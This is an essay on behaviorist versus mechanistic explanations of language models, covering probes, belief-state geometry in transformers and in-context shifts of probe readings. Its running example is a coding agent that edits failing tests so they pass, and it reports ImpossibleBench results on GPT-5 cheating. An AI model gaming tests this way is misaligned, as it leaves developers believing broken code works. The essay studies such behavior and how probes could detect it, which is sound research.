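| Comparison | An easy bug, a correct test, and a user who accepts an honest report of failure | Editing should be rare; if it is common, something other than difficulty or pressure is behind it |
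| Passing counts | A hard bug and a correct test; either the visible tests or a separate hidden set decides whether the work succeeds | If editing is common only when the visible tests decide, passing maintains it |
| Way out | The same hard bug, with or without permission to hand it to a person | If permission reduces editing, the edits served to escape the task |
| Approval | The same hard bug, with a user who either praises reports of success or responds neutrally | If praise increases editing, approval maintains it |
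| Faulty test | A test that either contradicts the specification or agrees with it | If the agent edits only the faulty test, it is correcting errors |
| No consequence | The same hard bug, but nobody runs the tests or reads the report | If editing continues, none of these consequences is needed to keep it going |

*ImpossibleBench* came close to comparing a model's behavior with and without a way out of the task. GPT-5 cheated far less under the prompt that told it to stop and explain than under the loosest prompt, perhaps because the loosest prompt left it no other way to finish. However, the loosest prompt also asked it to pass all the tests, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having a way out from the effect of what the user seemed to want. A functional analysis would change one of these at a time.

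The procedure also relies on a child learning from repeated consequences, and what happens in one session can affect the next. A coding agent's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it works, and every run starts afresh. A consequence can therefore influence the agent only through the context, either because the prompt announces it, which Skinner would call an antecedent, or because the agent encounters it several times within one session. Such an experiment could show which outcomes the agent is sensitive to now. To learn which rewards made it sensitive to them, researchers would have to train copies of the model with different rewards.

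### Behavior analysis for machines

Lanovaz (2022), in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, proposed that behavior analysts study machines as they study animals. One motive was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and was posting racist messages within 24 hours, forcing the company to step in. Tay's engineers did not foresee this even though they knew its code, but Lanovaz suggests they might have if they had experimented with different inputs.

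Lanovaz defines machine behavior as any observable change that a machine produces in its environment, and analyzes it with the same three terms used for a rat's behavior. In one proposed experiment, the experimenter says a made-up word to a robot at set times, with a neutral expression. The experimenter then repeats the procedure but smiles whenever the robot responds within two seconds. If the robot's designers have programmed smiles as a reinforcer, the robot should come to respond to the word more often. Researchers could then vary the delay before the smile, or repeat the experiment with robots that have different histories.

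Lanovaz leaves a machine's internal state to engineers, much as psychologists leave the brain to physiologists. But Lanovaz also holds that scientists should be able to predict a machine's behavior given enough experiments and access to all its initial conditions, including the random numbers a network starts with. So even on this account, a complete prediction requires some facts about the machine's internals.

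Bugallo (2026) gives a radical-behaviorist account of language models and takes their success as evidence that Skinner was right about intelligence in general. In this account, a model's output corresponds to overt behavior, the activity of its hidden layers to covert behavior, and a prompt to a combination of stimuli that evokes a response. An answer is a chain of responses in which each token helps produce the next. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights during training, corresponds to the law of effect, the principle that consequences make behaviors more or less frequent.

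Bugallo thinks it is futile to trace how a computational structure produced a given act, because many different structures could have produced the same act under the same environmental pressures. Mechanists conclude from the same fact that researchers must look inside the model. The disagreement is about whether those structures would keep behaving alike in new situations. The early and late versions of the modular-addition network did not, which counts against Bugallo's view.

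The comparison between gradient descent and reinforcement is also looser than Bugallo suggests. A language model first learns to predict existing text, and each step of this training changes the weights roughly as follows:

change in weights ∝ ∇ log p(next token in the text | earlier tokens)

The expression on the right is the direction that most increases the log probability of the token. In the later stage that engineers call reinforcement learning, the simplest rule is:

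change in weights ∝ reward × ∇ log p(the model's own response | context)

The second rule, reinforcement learning, resembles the law of effect. The model responds, a score follows, and a high score makes the response more likely. Under the first rule, the model doesn't respond at all. The text supplies the right token whatever the model would have written, which is more like moving a rat's paw onto the lever than waiting for the rat to press it. Even in reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, and the model doesn't have to encounter it as a rat encounters food.

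Lanovaz acknowledges that learning may work very differently inside machines and animals, but defends using the same vocabulary for both because it describes only how the environment affects behavior. That seems reasonable as long as nobody takes the shared words as evidence of shared laws. For example, Wille and Lange report that occasional rewards produce steadier behavior than constant ones, but this finding comes from research on living creatures, and researchers would have to test it separately on language models.

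### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue against relying on probes on contextualist grounds, though they don't accept Skinner's whole program. They examine attempts to find beliefs inside language models, usually with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They discuss Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's standard that a belief should generally be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across topics and guide what the system does.

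Probes have had mixed success in meeting parts of this standard. An early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, though later work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a clearer distinction between true and false in larger models. The choice of labels also matters. Researchers probing Othello-GPT got very different results when they labeled the board relative to the player whose turn it was than when they labeled it black and white. Similarly, a probe for truth might respond to something that usually accompanies truth, such as wide acceptance among experts.

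Even a probe that avoids these problems might not detect a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A climber who thinks an old rope would probably hold may still plan the climb as if it wouldn't. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action and have to be somewhat consistent with each other. But unlike beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, acceptances change with what is at stake, so the same climber would use the rope to tie up a parcel.

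To tell whether a model believes a claim or has only accepted it for convenience, we therefore have to raise the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and then change the evidence while keeping the stakes the same. Suppose the coding agent writes that a test is wrong and edits it. If it also calls the test wrong when nothing depends on passing, it may believe the claim. If it does so only after failing to fix the code, it has at most accepted the claim because it was convenient. A single reading of the model's internal state for "this test is wrong" would look the same in both cases.

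A mechanist could reply that researchers could take probe readings while varying the stakes. If the reading rose every time the agent got stuck, regardless of the test, that would be good evidence of acceptance from the activations. Friedman and Duede consider current probes too coarse for this and think that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself, but better probes might still work. Their argument is stronger as a call for researchers to vary the context, whether they study behavior or activations.

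*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a model behaved differently despite similar probe readings. Researchers gave a small language model a deliberately broken tool and compared six conditions, with 50 runs of each. In one, a text written in the first person made the model more likely to abandon the task. Another text produced similar readings on seven of eight emotion probes, but the model behaved as it did at baseline. Someone relying on those seven probes would have expected the same behavior in both conditions. The two texts must have affected the model's activations differently for its behavior to differ, but the eight probes capture only a small part of its internal state.

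Friedman and Duede model their approach on neuroscience. In 2017, John Krakauer and colleagues argued that neuroscientists had focused too much on brain circuits and needed to begin with behavior. They wrote that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone. A researcher has to see birds fly, and notice that they flap their wings and not their feet, before asking what feathers contribute.

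Their more detailed example is a fish that finds objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. When two such fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Scientists first mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realized that such wide signals mostly resemble communication from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. A probing study that uses only one kind of prompt could miss part of a model's mechanism in the same way.

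For a language model, Friedman and Duede regard conversation, broadly understood, as the natural environment, and name four dimensions along which to vary it:

- the weights and standing instructions, for instance through different training data or fine-tuning
- the prompt, from the kind of request down to the order of the words
- the tools available to the model
- how much of the earlier conversation the model has in its context, and what it contains

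*ImpossibleBench* varied all four to some extent. Friedman and Duede also ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Fixing a hundred easy bugs honestly is not a severe test of the agent's honesty, because a dishonest agent would have had no reason to cheat on them. Even a severe test supports a conclusion only about the contexts it covers, which Friedman and Duede welcome as a reason for caution.

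They expect interpretability to produce important results, but not a full explanation or even the largest part of one. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom they discuss, go further and argue that mechanistic findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states.

### Sentences nobody has heard before

Behaviorism lost its leading position in psychology partly because critics thought it could not explain new behavior. In 1959 Noam Chomsky pointed out that children of four or five can produce and understand an almost limitless number of sentences they have never heard. Nobody teaches them by rewarding the word "house" in front of one house after another. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with an abstract grammar. Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that even basic behavior requires a language-like system of internal representations. According to *The end of radical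 concept nativism* (2025), Fodor's point was that psychology reduces neither to behaviorism nor to neuroscience, so it only partly supports mechanists.

Cognitivists, who explain behavior by such inner representations, also object that a history affects behavior only through the way an individual represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has often been rewarded for pointing at ice cream. Those rewards will have no effect when the person doesn't recognize the ice cream in front of them. Likewise, an agent that had often been rewarded for passing tests would have to recognize that a file contains a test for those rewards to affect its behavior.

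Bugallo replies that conditioning produces many small associations, which a new prompt can combine in ways that never occurred in training. A network with enough capacity also learns abstract rules, because following them reduces error more efficiently than matching surface patterns. On this view, language models disprove Chomsky's claim that language is too complex for associative learning.

*The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how reinforcement could establish grammatical forms among human speakers. In its simplest model, speakers see a scene, such as a cat walking on grass, and have one of two messages to express about it. The probability that they use a phrase for the first message is

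p = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + α)

where c₁ and c₂ count the earlier phrases that expressed each message and α is a constant. Every successful phrase adds 1 to its count. If α is 10 and c₂ is 0, the probability is 1 in 11 after one success and 1 in 2 after ten. This explains how a habit of speech takes hold, but the speakers in the simplest model choose only whether to use a phrase that is already available to them, which leaves Chomsky's question about new sentences unanswered.

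Language models are the better reply because they show that a system without a built-in grammar can learn to write new grammatical sentences by predicting text. But they train on far more language than any child hears, so they don't show that children learn this way.

The cognitivist's point about representation is harder to answer. A list of the modular-addition network's training examples would not have shown which of its two methods it would use on a new sum. A contextualist can reply that the length of training is also part of the network's history, and that testing it on a few new sums would have shown which method it used. This reply works well for arithmetic, where the tester knows what a new case looks like, but someone testing a coding agent has to guess which new repositories will matter, and knowing the mechanism could help.

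## Whether the present state holds everything the past contributes

Knowing a model's mechanism helps with unfamiliar cases only if the mechanism still contains whatever the past contributed to the model's behavior. Mechanists argue that it must.

A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but a forecaster who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more from the barometer. Philosophers of science say that the air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. In the same way, a language model's present state screens off its past from its next token:

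p(next token | weights, cache, latest token, sampling rule, whole past) = p(next token | weights, cache, latest token, sampling rule)

The sampling rule is how the surrounding software picks a token from the model's probabilities. The two sides are equal because training and context affect the output only through the present state. Until a user or a tool adds something to the context, the model writes all the new text, so the same state also determines the probability of every complete response, including one that edits a test. Two agents in exactly the same state would be equally likely to make that edit, even if their developers had rewarded one for passing tests and the other for honest reports.

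### The same argument in reverse

Contextualists can accept all of this, because the cache is only the context in another form. The model can recompute it from the text, so given the weights and the text, the cache adds no information about the next token. Likewise, someone who had the training program, the data in order, the starting weights and every random number could in principle recompute the finished weights. Both a complete state and a complete history are therefore enough for prediction, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

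Mechanists do have practical reasons to study the present state. Rerunning a training history would cost as much as the original training, whereas the finished weights are already stored in a file. Researchers can also edit the present state, which they can't do with the past.

The cache can hold information that the text doesn't if someone has interfered with the model. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, steered a Gemma model while it wrote and rebuilt its cache from the visible text before every token. Without this rebuilding, the cache would have carried traces of earlier steering, and the text alone would not have been enough to work out the model's next prediction.

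The equation also requires the whole state, and a probe reads only a small part of it. Two contexts can give the same probe reading but leave the model in different states. Knowing the context then improves the prediction, as happened with the two texts in the broken-tool experiment.

An agent's files and tools are outside its internal state, so predicting its work requires knowing the state of both the agent and the project.

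### Pasts that make no difference

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics, defines precisely what a state has to retain. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) treats two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, and calls each group of equivalent pasts a causal state.

*The Elusive Present* (2015) gives the example of a source of 0s and 1s that never produces two 1s in a row. After a 0, either symbol is equally likely, and after a 1, the next symbol must be 0. Of the 144 possible sequences of ten symbols, 89 end in 0 and 55 end in 1. All the sequences that end in 0 give the same probabilities for what follows, and all those that end in 1 share a different set of probabilities. An observer can therefore predict the source as well from the last symbol as from the whole sequence.

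Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, calculate how much information this takes when the 0s and 1s in the example are swapped, so that no two 0s occur in a row. They get 0.918 bits, slightly less than the one bit that two equally common states would take, because one of the two causal states is twice as common as the other.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states predict the future as well as the complete past does, and that no smaller set of states can do so. They write that once we know the present state, "what has gone before makes no difference". Their proofs assume that the source's statistics stay the same over time. They also use "causal" in what they call an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event causes another if the second follows the first with a regular probability, and their theory does not address the purpose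 of an event.

### Belief states inside transformers

An observer usually cannot tell from the symbols exactly which state a source is in, and can only give each possible state a probability. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random bit, which is 0 only half the time. The next symbol is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 0 appears, the observer knows exactly where the source is, because two 0s in a row occur only when the random bit is 0 and the fixed 0 follows it.

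The observer's probabilities for the possible states are together called a belief state. Each new symbol updates it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × p(this symbol and a move to j | state i)

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict such sources and looked for belief states in their activations. One source had three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream that best matched the belief states, and the activations reproduced the fractal on that plane. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression placed every point at the center of the triangle, so the regression had not created the fractal itself.

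Another source produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction and differ only in what they imply about later symbols. The transformer represented these states differently even though it was trained only to predict the next symbol. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). However, the belief states appeared only in the combined activations of every layer, not in any single layer, so the single-layer probes that most studies use would have missed them.

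Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a small transformer computes these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens at once. Attention approximated the update by summing a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on distant ones. The next step in the layer turned this sum into something close to the exact belief state.

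Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on such sources. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 sources and fitted probes to the activations late in the sequence. The probes' R² at the best layer ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. They then edited the activations at the last ten letters to encode a belief state from a different sequence. When they made this edit in the final third of the layers, the model's predictions matched the new belief state instead of the one implied by the letters in its context.

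This comes close to directly demonstrating screening-off, since the prediction changed with the state while the text stayed the same. Edits to early layers were less effective, as later layers seemed to restore the original prediction, presumably using parts of the state that the edit had not changed. The researchers had also chosen sources that the models could predict well, and could not establish whether the edits affected predictions beyond the current token.

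The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Jerpelea steered Gemma along one of eight directions at a time, occasionally moving to a neighboring direction on a ring, and trained a small transformer on the resulting text. A probe on that transformer recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer scored 0.41 on the same text, although it had trained on text in which the direction jumped at random. Most of the score therefore seems to come from recognizing the current direction, and only a small part from knowing which directions tend to follow it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves open whether models hold belief states of this kind for natural variables such as the type of discourse. Shai and colleagues expect that a complete belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the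 residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress it.

The relevant state for an agent includes the state of whatever it interacts with. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on exchanges between two simple automata, each of which took the other's output as its input. To predict the exchange, an observer has to track the memories of both. The transformers learned to do this and kept their beliefs about each automaton in a separate part of the residual stream. Replacing the belief about one automaton moved the prediction about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, though this did not work for every pair. If one automaton is the coding agent and the other is the project it works on, an observer needs to track the project's state as well as the agent's memory.

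### What a sufficient state forgets

A state can be enough to predict the future without revealing the past. Someone who knows only that the last symbol was 0 can predict the source's future output as well as someone who knows the whole history, but cannot tell which of the 89 sequences came before.

A transformer's activations are less compact than a belief state. Shai and colleagues found the fractal of belief states in 2 of 64 dimensions, and the other 62 may differ between pasts that lead to the same belief state. The key-value cache also has a separate entry for every token, so it probably preserves much of the text.

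Weights retain less of the past. Under the simplest rule for reinforcement learning, a response that earns a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged. If two training runs were identical except that in one of them the model also tried a thousand times to edit tests and earned zero each time, both would end with the same weights. The two models would behave alike, and no inspection could show which of them had made the attempts. This doesn't matter for predicting the model, but it may matter a great deal to a developer who wants to know how a tendency arose and how to keep it out of the next model.

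### Skinner's physiologist

Skinner accepted that the past affects behavior by changing the organism. In Chapter 13 of *About Behaviorism* (1974), excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he expected "the physiologist of the future" to show how reinforcement changes an organism and why the changed organism behaves differently, perhaps much later. He called this an important advance over behavioral analysis, which can only connect behavior to events separated from it in time. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he added that an omniscient physiologist should be able to change behavior by changing the organism directly. Steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by changing its activations, are a modest version of this.

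*Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* (Overskeid, 2018) quotes Skinner on two gaps in any behavioral account that only brain science can fill. One is between the environment's action on an organism and the organism's response, and the other is between a consequence and the change in behavior that follows. In a language model, activations fill the gap between prompt and response, weight updates fill the gap between reward and changed behavior, and a developer can record both the activations and the updates.

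Skinner therefore concedes the principle behind screening-off. He does not concede that physiology could overturn the laws of behavior, and he is right that it could not. If experiments show that an agent edits tests only when its success depends on passing them, a complete account of its weights has to explain that result. Skinner's physiologist also needs some history, because nobody can show how reinforcement changed an organism without knowing what the reinforcement was.

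Skinner argued for studying history partly because people had little access to anything else. In a passage quoted in *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022), he writes that an organism behaves as it does because of its current structure, but that most of this structure is beyond introspection. For the time being, he thought, psychologists had to rely on a person's genetic and environmental history. The position is almost reversed for language models, since a developer can inspect every weight, while outsiders rarely see the training data. Overskeid warns that researchers who look for causes only in the environment may overlook the most effective thing to change.

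### Why a failing test leads to an edit

The past can help explain behavior as well as predict it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools and the furnace comes on, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring of the thermostat, which explains why the drop turns on the furnace. If the electrician had wired the thermostat differently, the same drop could have opened the garage door.

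The failing test is a triggering cause of the coding agent's edit, and the training that made failing tests lead to edits is a structuring cause. Someone who can examine a thermostat's wiring doesn't need to know about the electrician to predict when the furnace will come on. Likewise, once we know the agent's weights, knowing about its training doesn't help us predict its next act. But describing the weights in more detail will not explain why they connect failing tests to edits.

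Dretske thought that an animal's internal states get their role through learning. A state that happens to indicate food comes to control a movement because making that movement in that state led to food in the past. Even if a researcher found a direction in a coding agent's activations that responds to failing tests and causes edits, the researcher would need evidence about training to show that rewards for passing tests had given the direction this role.

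### Hearts and Swampman

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory of function also relies on history. It defines a trait's function as whatever earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it was passed on. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive. They also make a thumping noise, but that is not why we have them. A trait can have a function that it rarely or never performs. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, though most never do, and a deformed heart is still for pumping even if it cannot pump.

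Suppose the coding agent's developers wanted working code but rewarded passing tests, and editing tests became common because it earned the reward. If we extend this theory to training, the function of the edits is to make tests pass, so each successful edit does what training selected it to do and fails only by the developers' standard. Someone who asks what an edit is for should therefore specify whether they mean the history of selection or the developers' intentions.

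Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment tests how far history matters. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought the copy could not recognize the friends, because it had never met them, or mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them. Millikan accepts a similar result for functions, so that even Swampman's heart does not have the function of pumping blood until it has a suitable history.

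The language-model equivalent of Swampman is a file that comes from a random number generator and happens to be identical to a trained model's weights. An ordinary copy of the weights is not a Swampman, because copying passes on what training selected. A model run from the random file would give the same probabilities for every prompt and cheat as often as the trained model, so a user would have the same reasons to worry about either. The file's history may determine what its behavior is for, in Millikan's sense, but it doesn't change what that behavior will be.

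Many people think that Swampman's heart obviously has a function. Robert Cummins's 1975 account fits this intuition because it defines a part's function as what the part contributes to some ability of the system that contains it. A heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how blood circulates, and that is equally true of Swampman's heart. Much of interpretability research implicitly uses this idea. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers can understand a component only through what it contributes to the behavior of the whole, and that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. The best division depends on what the researchers want to explain.

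Critics of Cummins object that his account assigns functions too freely, since it would count thumping as a function of the heart because the sound helps doctors diagnose disease. The account also makes it hard to say that a part has malfunctioned. If a model's refusal mechanism stops working under an odd prompt, a description of its causal role shows only that the mechanism behaves differently there. A mechanist can answer that the standard for failure comes from the people who built or use the model, who can state what they want without tracing how training produced it.

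The case for needing a model's history is stronger when the question is what its words mean. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) uses Millikan's theory to argue that a model's words are meaningful because they depend on an existing language. On such a view, the same output from two identical networks could mean different things if the networks belonged to different linguistic communities. Grindrod concludes that inspecting a model may not settle what its words mean, but that its internal workings still matter.

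The function of an edit can mean either the consequences that led training to favor such edits or the consequences that now affect how likely the agent is to edit. Functional analysis tests for the second kind. The weights determine how the agent would respond if any of those consequences changed, so a mechanist can hope to find the function in this second sense without knowing the history.

### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

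An object's present dispositions can depend on more than its internal state. In 2003, McKitrick argued against Lewis's view that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. The counterexamples include Shoemaker's key and weight. An object that would push a scale to six kilograms on Earth would push it to only one on the Moon. In another of McKitrick's examples, water has the disposition to dissolve the contents of somebody's pocket if the pocket contains salt, but not if it contains stones.

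Agents have many dispositions of this kind. For example, whether an agent is disposed to reveal a customer's password depends on whether its files contain one. A mechanist can reply that the weights have a more basic disposition, to reveal on request any password the agent finds, and that the rest is a fact about the files. That distinction is reasonable, but a company that wants to know whether its agent could leak a password needs to know what is in the files too, and inspecting the model won't tell it that.

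### How much the argument settles

Because the present state screens off the past, it is enough to predict what a model will do next, provided the observer has all of the state and the model takes in nothing new from outside. An observer who has only a probe reading may still predict better by also looking at the transcript.

The argument also implies that the weights determine how a model would respond in every other context, because the formula for its next token applies to any text. Someone who could work out all of those responses would learn nothing more about them from the training history. But nobody can do this, and the activations from one context do not contain the responses for the others, so training history may still be useful evidence about untested situations.

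As for an act's purpose, the weights determine, at least in principle, which consequences the agent is sensitive to now. They don't necessarily record which rewards produced that sensitivity.

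## In-context learning and the changing meaning of a reading

A model's whole present state is enough to predict its next token, but a probe reads only one direction in that state. Researchers usually find the direction by running the model on short, simple prompts. They then use it to monitor long conversations and tasks, which makes sense only if a high reading means the same thing there. It might not, because of in-context learning, in which material in the context changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. If a conversation can change what a model does, it might also change what the direction represents.

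### A factuality probe in a long conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wanted a probe that could tell true answers from false ones, rather than just "yes" from "no", so they had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. They then checked the results by hand. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks whether the model has conscious experiences.

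The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. This let them see how Gemma represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained a probe on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

The first probe used only questions with no preceding context. It was then tested after a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every true answer. Within a few turns, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It had apparently learned something closer to "the right thing to answer here" than to truth. The two coincide in ordinary use because developers train models to answer truthfully.

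To separate the two, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set and still labeled the answers by the real facts. A direction that follows whatever the model is supposed to answer cannot fit both halves of such a set. They summarized the new probe's readings in a margin score:

margin = Σ over questions (reading for the factual answer − reading for the non-factual answer)

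Suppose a probe scores the answers to two questions. At the start, the factual answers score 2 and 1 and the non-factual ones −2 and −1, so the margin is 4 + 2 = 6. After a conversation, the factual answers score −1 and 0.5 and the non-factual ones 2 and 1. The margin is now −3 − 0.5 = −3.5, so the probe rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues put two conversations that Gemma had not written into its context as though it had. One, taken from an earlier publication, was about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. In both conversations, the margin for generic questions roughly held, but the margin for questions about the conversation's own subject turned negative.

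Gemma's answers changed too. The table gives the percentage Gemma got right, and guessing would score 50%. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not report.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
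| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong while still getting 95% of general facts right. The reversed reading therefore predicted Gemma's answers well but was a poor guide to the truth. On opposite day, the same probe follows the truth while the answers reverse, because the researchers trained the probe to do so. A lie detector has to follow the truth, but someone who has only the reading cannot tell whether it is following the truth or the model's answers in a new conversation.

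### What it takes to reverse the reading

The readings for the consciousness conversation shifted in much the same way when Gemma generated its replies live and the user's side was changed only where those replies required it. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

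Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly moved the readings. A story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. The subject therefore seems to matter less than whether the context presents the model as the one making the claims. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues favor role-playing over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation, although Geng and colleagues have described the effect of accumulating context as a change in belief.

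The researchers could partly undo the shift by adding a turn to the chakra conversation in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

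The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of its context. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, as Gemma had, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even with an empty context, which left no baseline for the longer conversations. The researchers also tried a method that finds directions without labeled answers by looking for consistent signals across yes/no questions. After a conversation, the method's accuracy often fell below chance even on generic questions.

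The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers steered with a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer. With an empty context, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still worked as intended. A developer who has checked a steering vector in one long conversation therefore cannot assume that it will work in another.

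These results cover a narrow range of concepts and only a few conversations, since each conversation needs its own set of questions. The researchers took the factuality readings after the answer was in the context, so the readings cannot show that the activations help produce answers. The steering experiment cannot show this either, because it acts at a different token. The researchers also say that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing, and that they have not found the mechanism behind the shifts.

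### Vectors that carry a task

Other directions keep their effect in very different contexts. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that show a model a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. Attention in each layer works through several heads, each of which brings in its own selection of information from earlier tokens. The researchers looked for the heads that carry information about what the task is.

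"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" averages each attention head's output over many prompts for the same task. It then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replaces one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If this raises the probability of the right answer, that head evidently carries part of the task. In GPT-J, an older open model, the paper keeps the 10 most effective of the 448 heads and adds up their average outputs to get the function vector.

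Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples often made the model do the task. Average accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the much larger Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues counted only cases that the model could solve when it had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word usually means, it gave the opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

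A mechanist can cite this as a state that context built and that kept its effect when researchers moved it to another context. But few of the tests used an opposing context like the chakra conversation. The closest were the prompts with shuffled answers, where the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. A list of mismatched words opposes the vector much less strongly than a long conversation in which the model has already taken a position would.

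### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Context can also change how a model represents the words themselves. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and took a random walk from neighbor to neighbor. They gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning any grid. To see whether the model had worked out the arrangement, they averaged its recent activations for each word and computed

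E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbors on the grid and 0 if they aren't. E is small when neighboring words have similar activations.

As the list grew, E fell, and a two-dimensional plot of the activations came to look like the grid. Soon after E reached its lowest point, the model rapidly got better at naming a valid next word. With a ring instead of the grid, "apple" and "orange" stayed close together in an early layer, as one would expect of two fruits, but in a later layer they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

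The days of the week were harder to rearrange. Models learn in training to represent them in a circle, and Park and colleagues used the context to put them on a ring in a different order. The usual circle remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the new ring appeared in the next two. Given enough context, the model still followed the new order, so someone who looked only at the first two directions would have seen the usual order and predicted the wrong day.

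Researchers can also find the opposite, a new structure that the model doesn't use. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert in a context if researchers can decode it there but it plays no part in the model's response. They gave four open models similar walks. The models usually continued a walk correctly when it was in their own half-finished reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a new reply, which put only a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. Their activations encoded the arrangement about equally well in both cases.

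### Prompts and steering as two ways to shift a belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how context and steering combine. They treat a model as weighing two hypotheses, for instance that it should answer as a psychopathic character or that it should answer normally. Its "belief" in the character is the probability it gives to that hypothesis. Examples of the character's answers are evidence for it, and steering changes how probable it was before any evidence came in. If p is the probability of the character, the log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), and on this scale the two effects simply add up:

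log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

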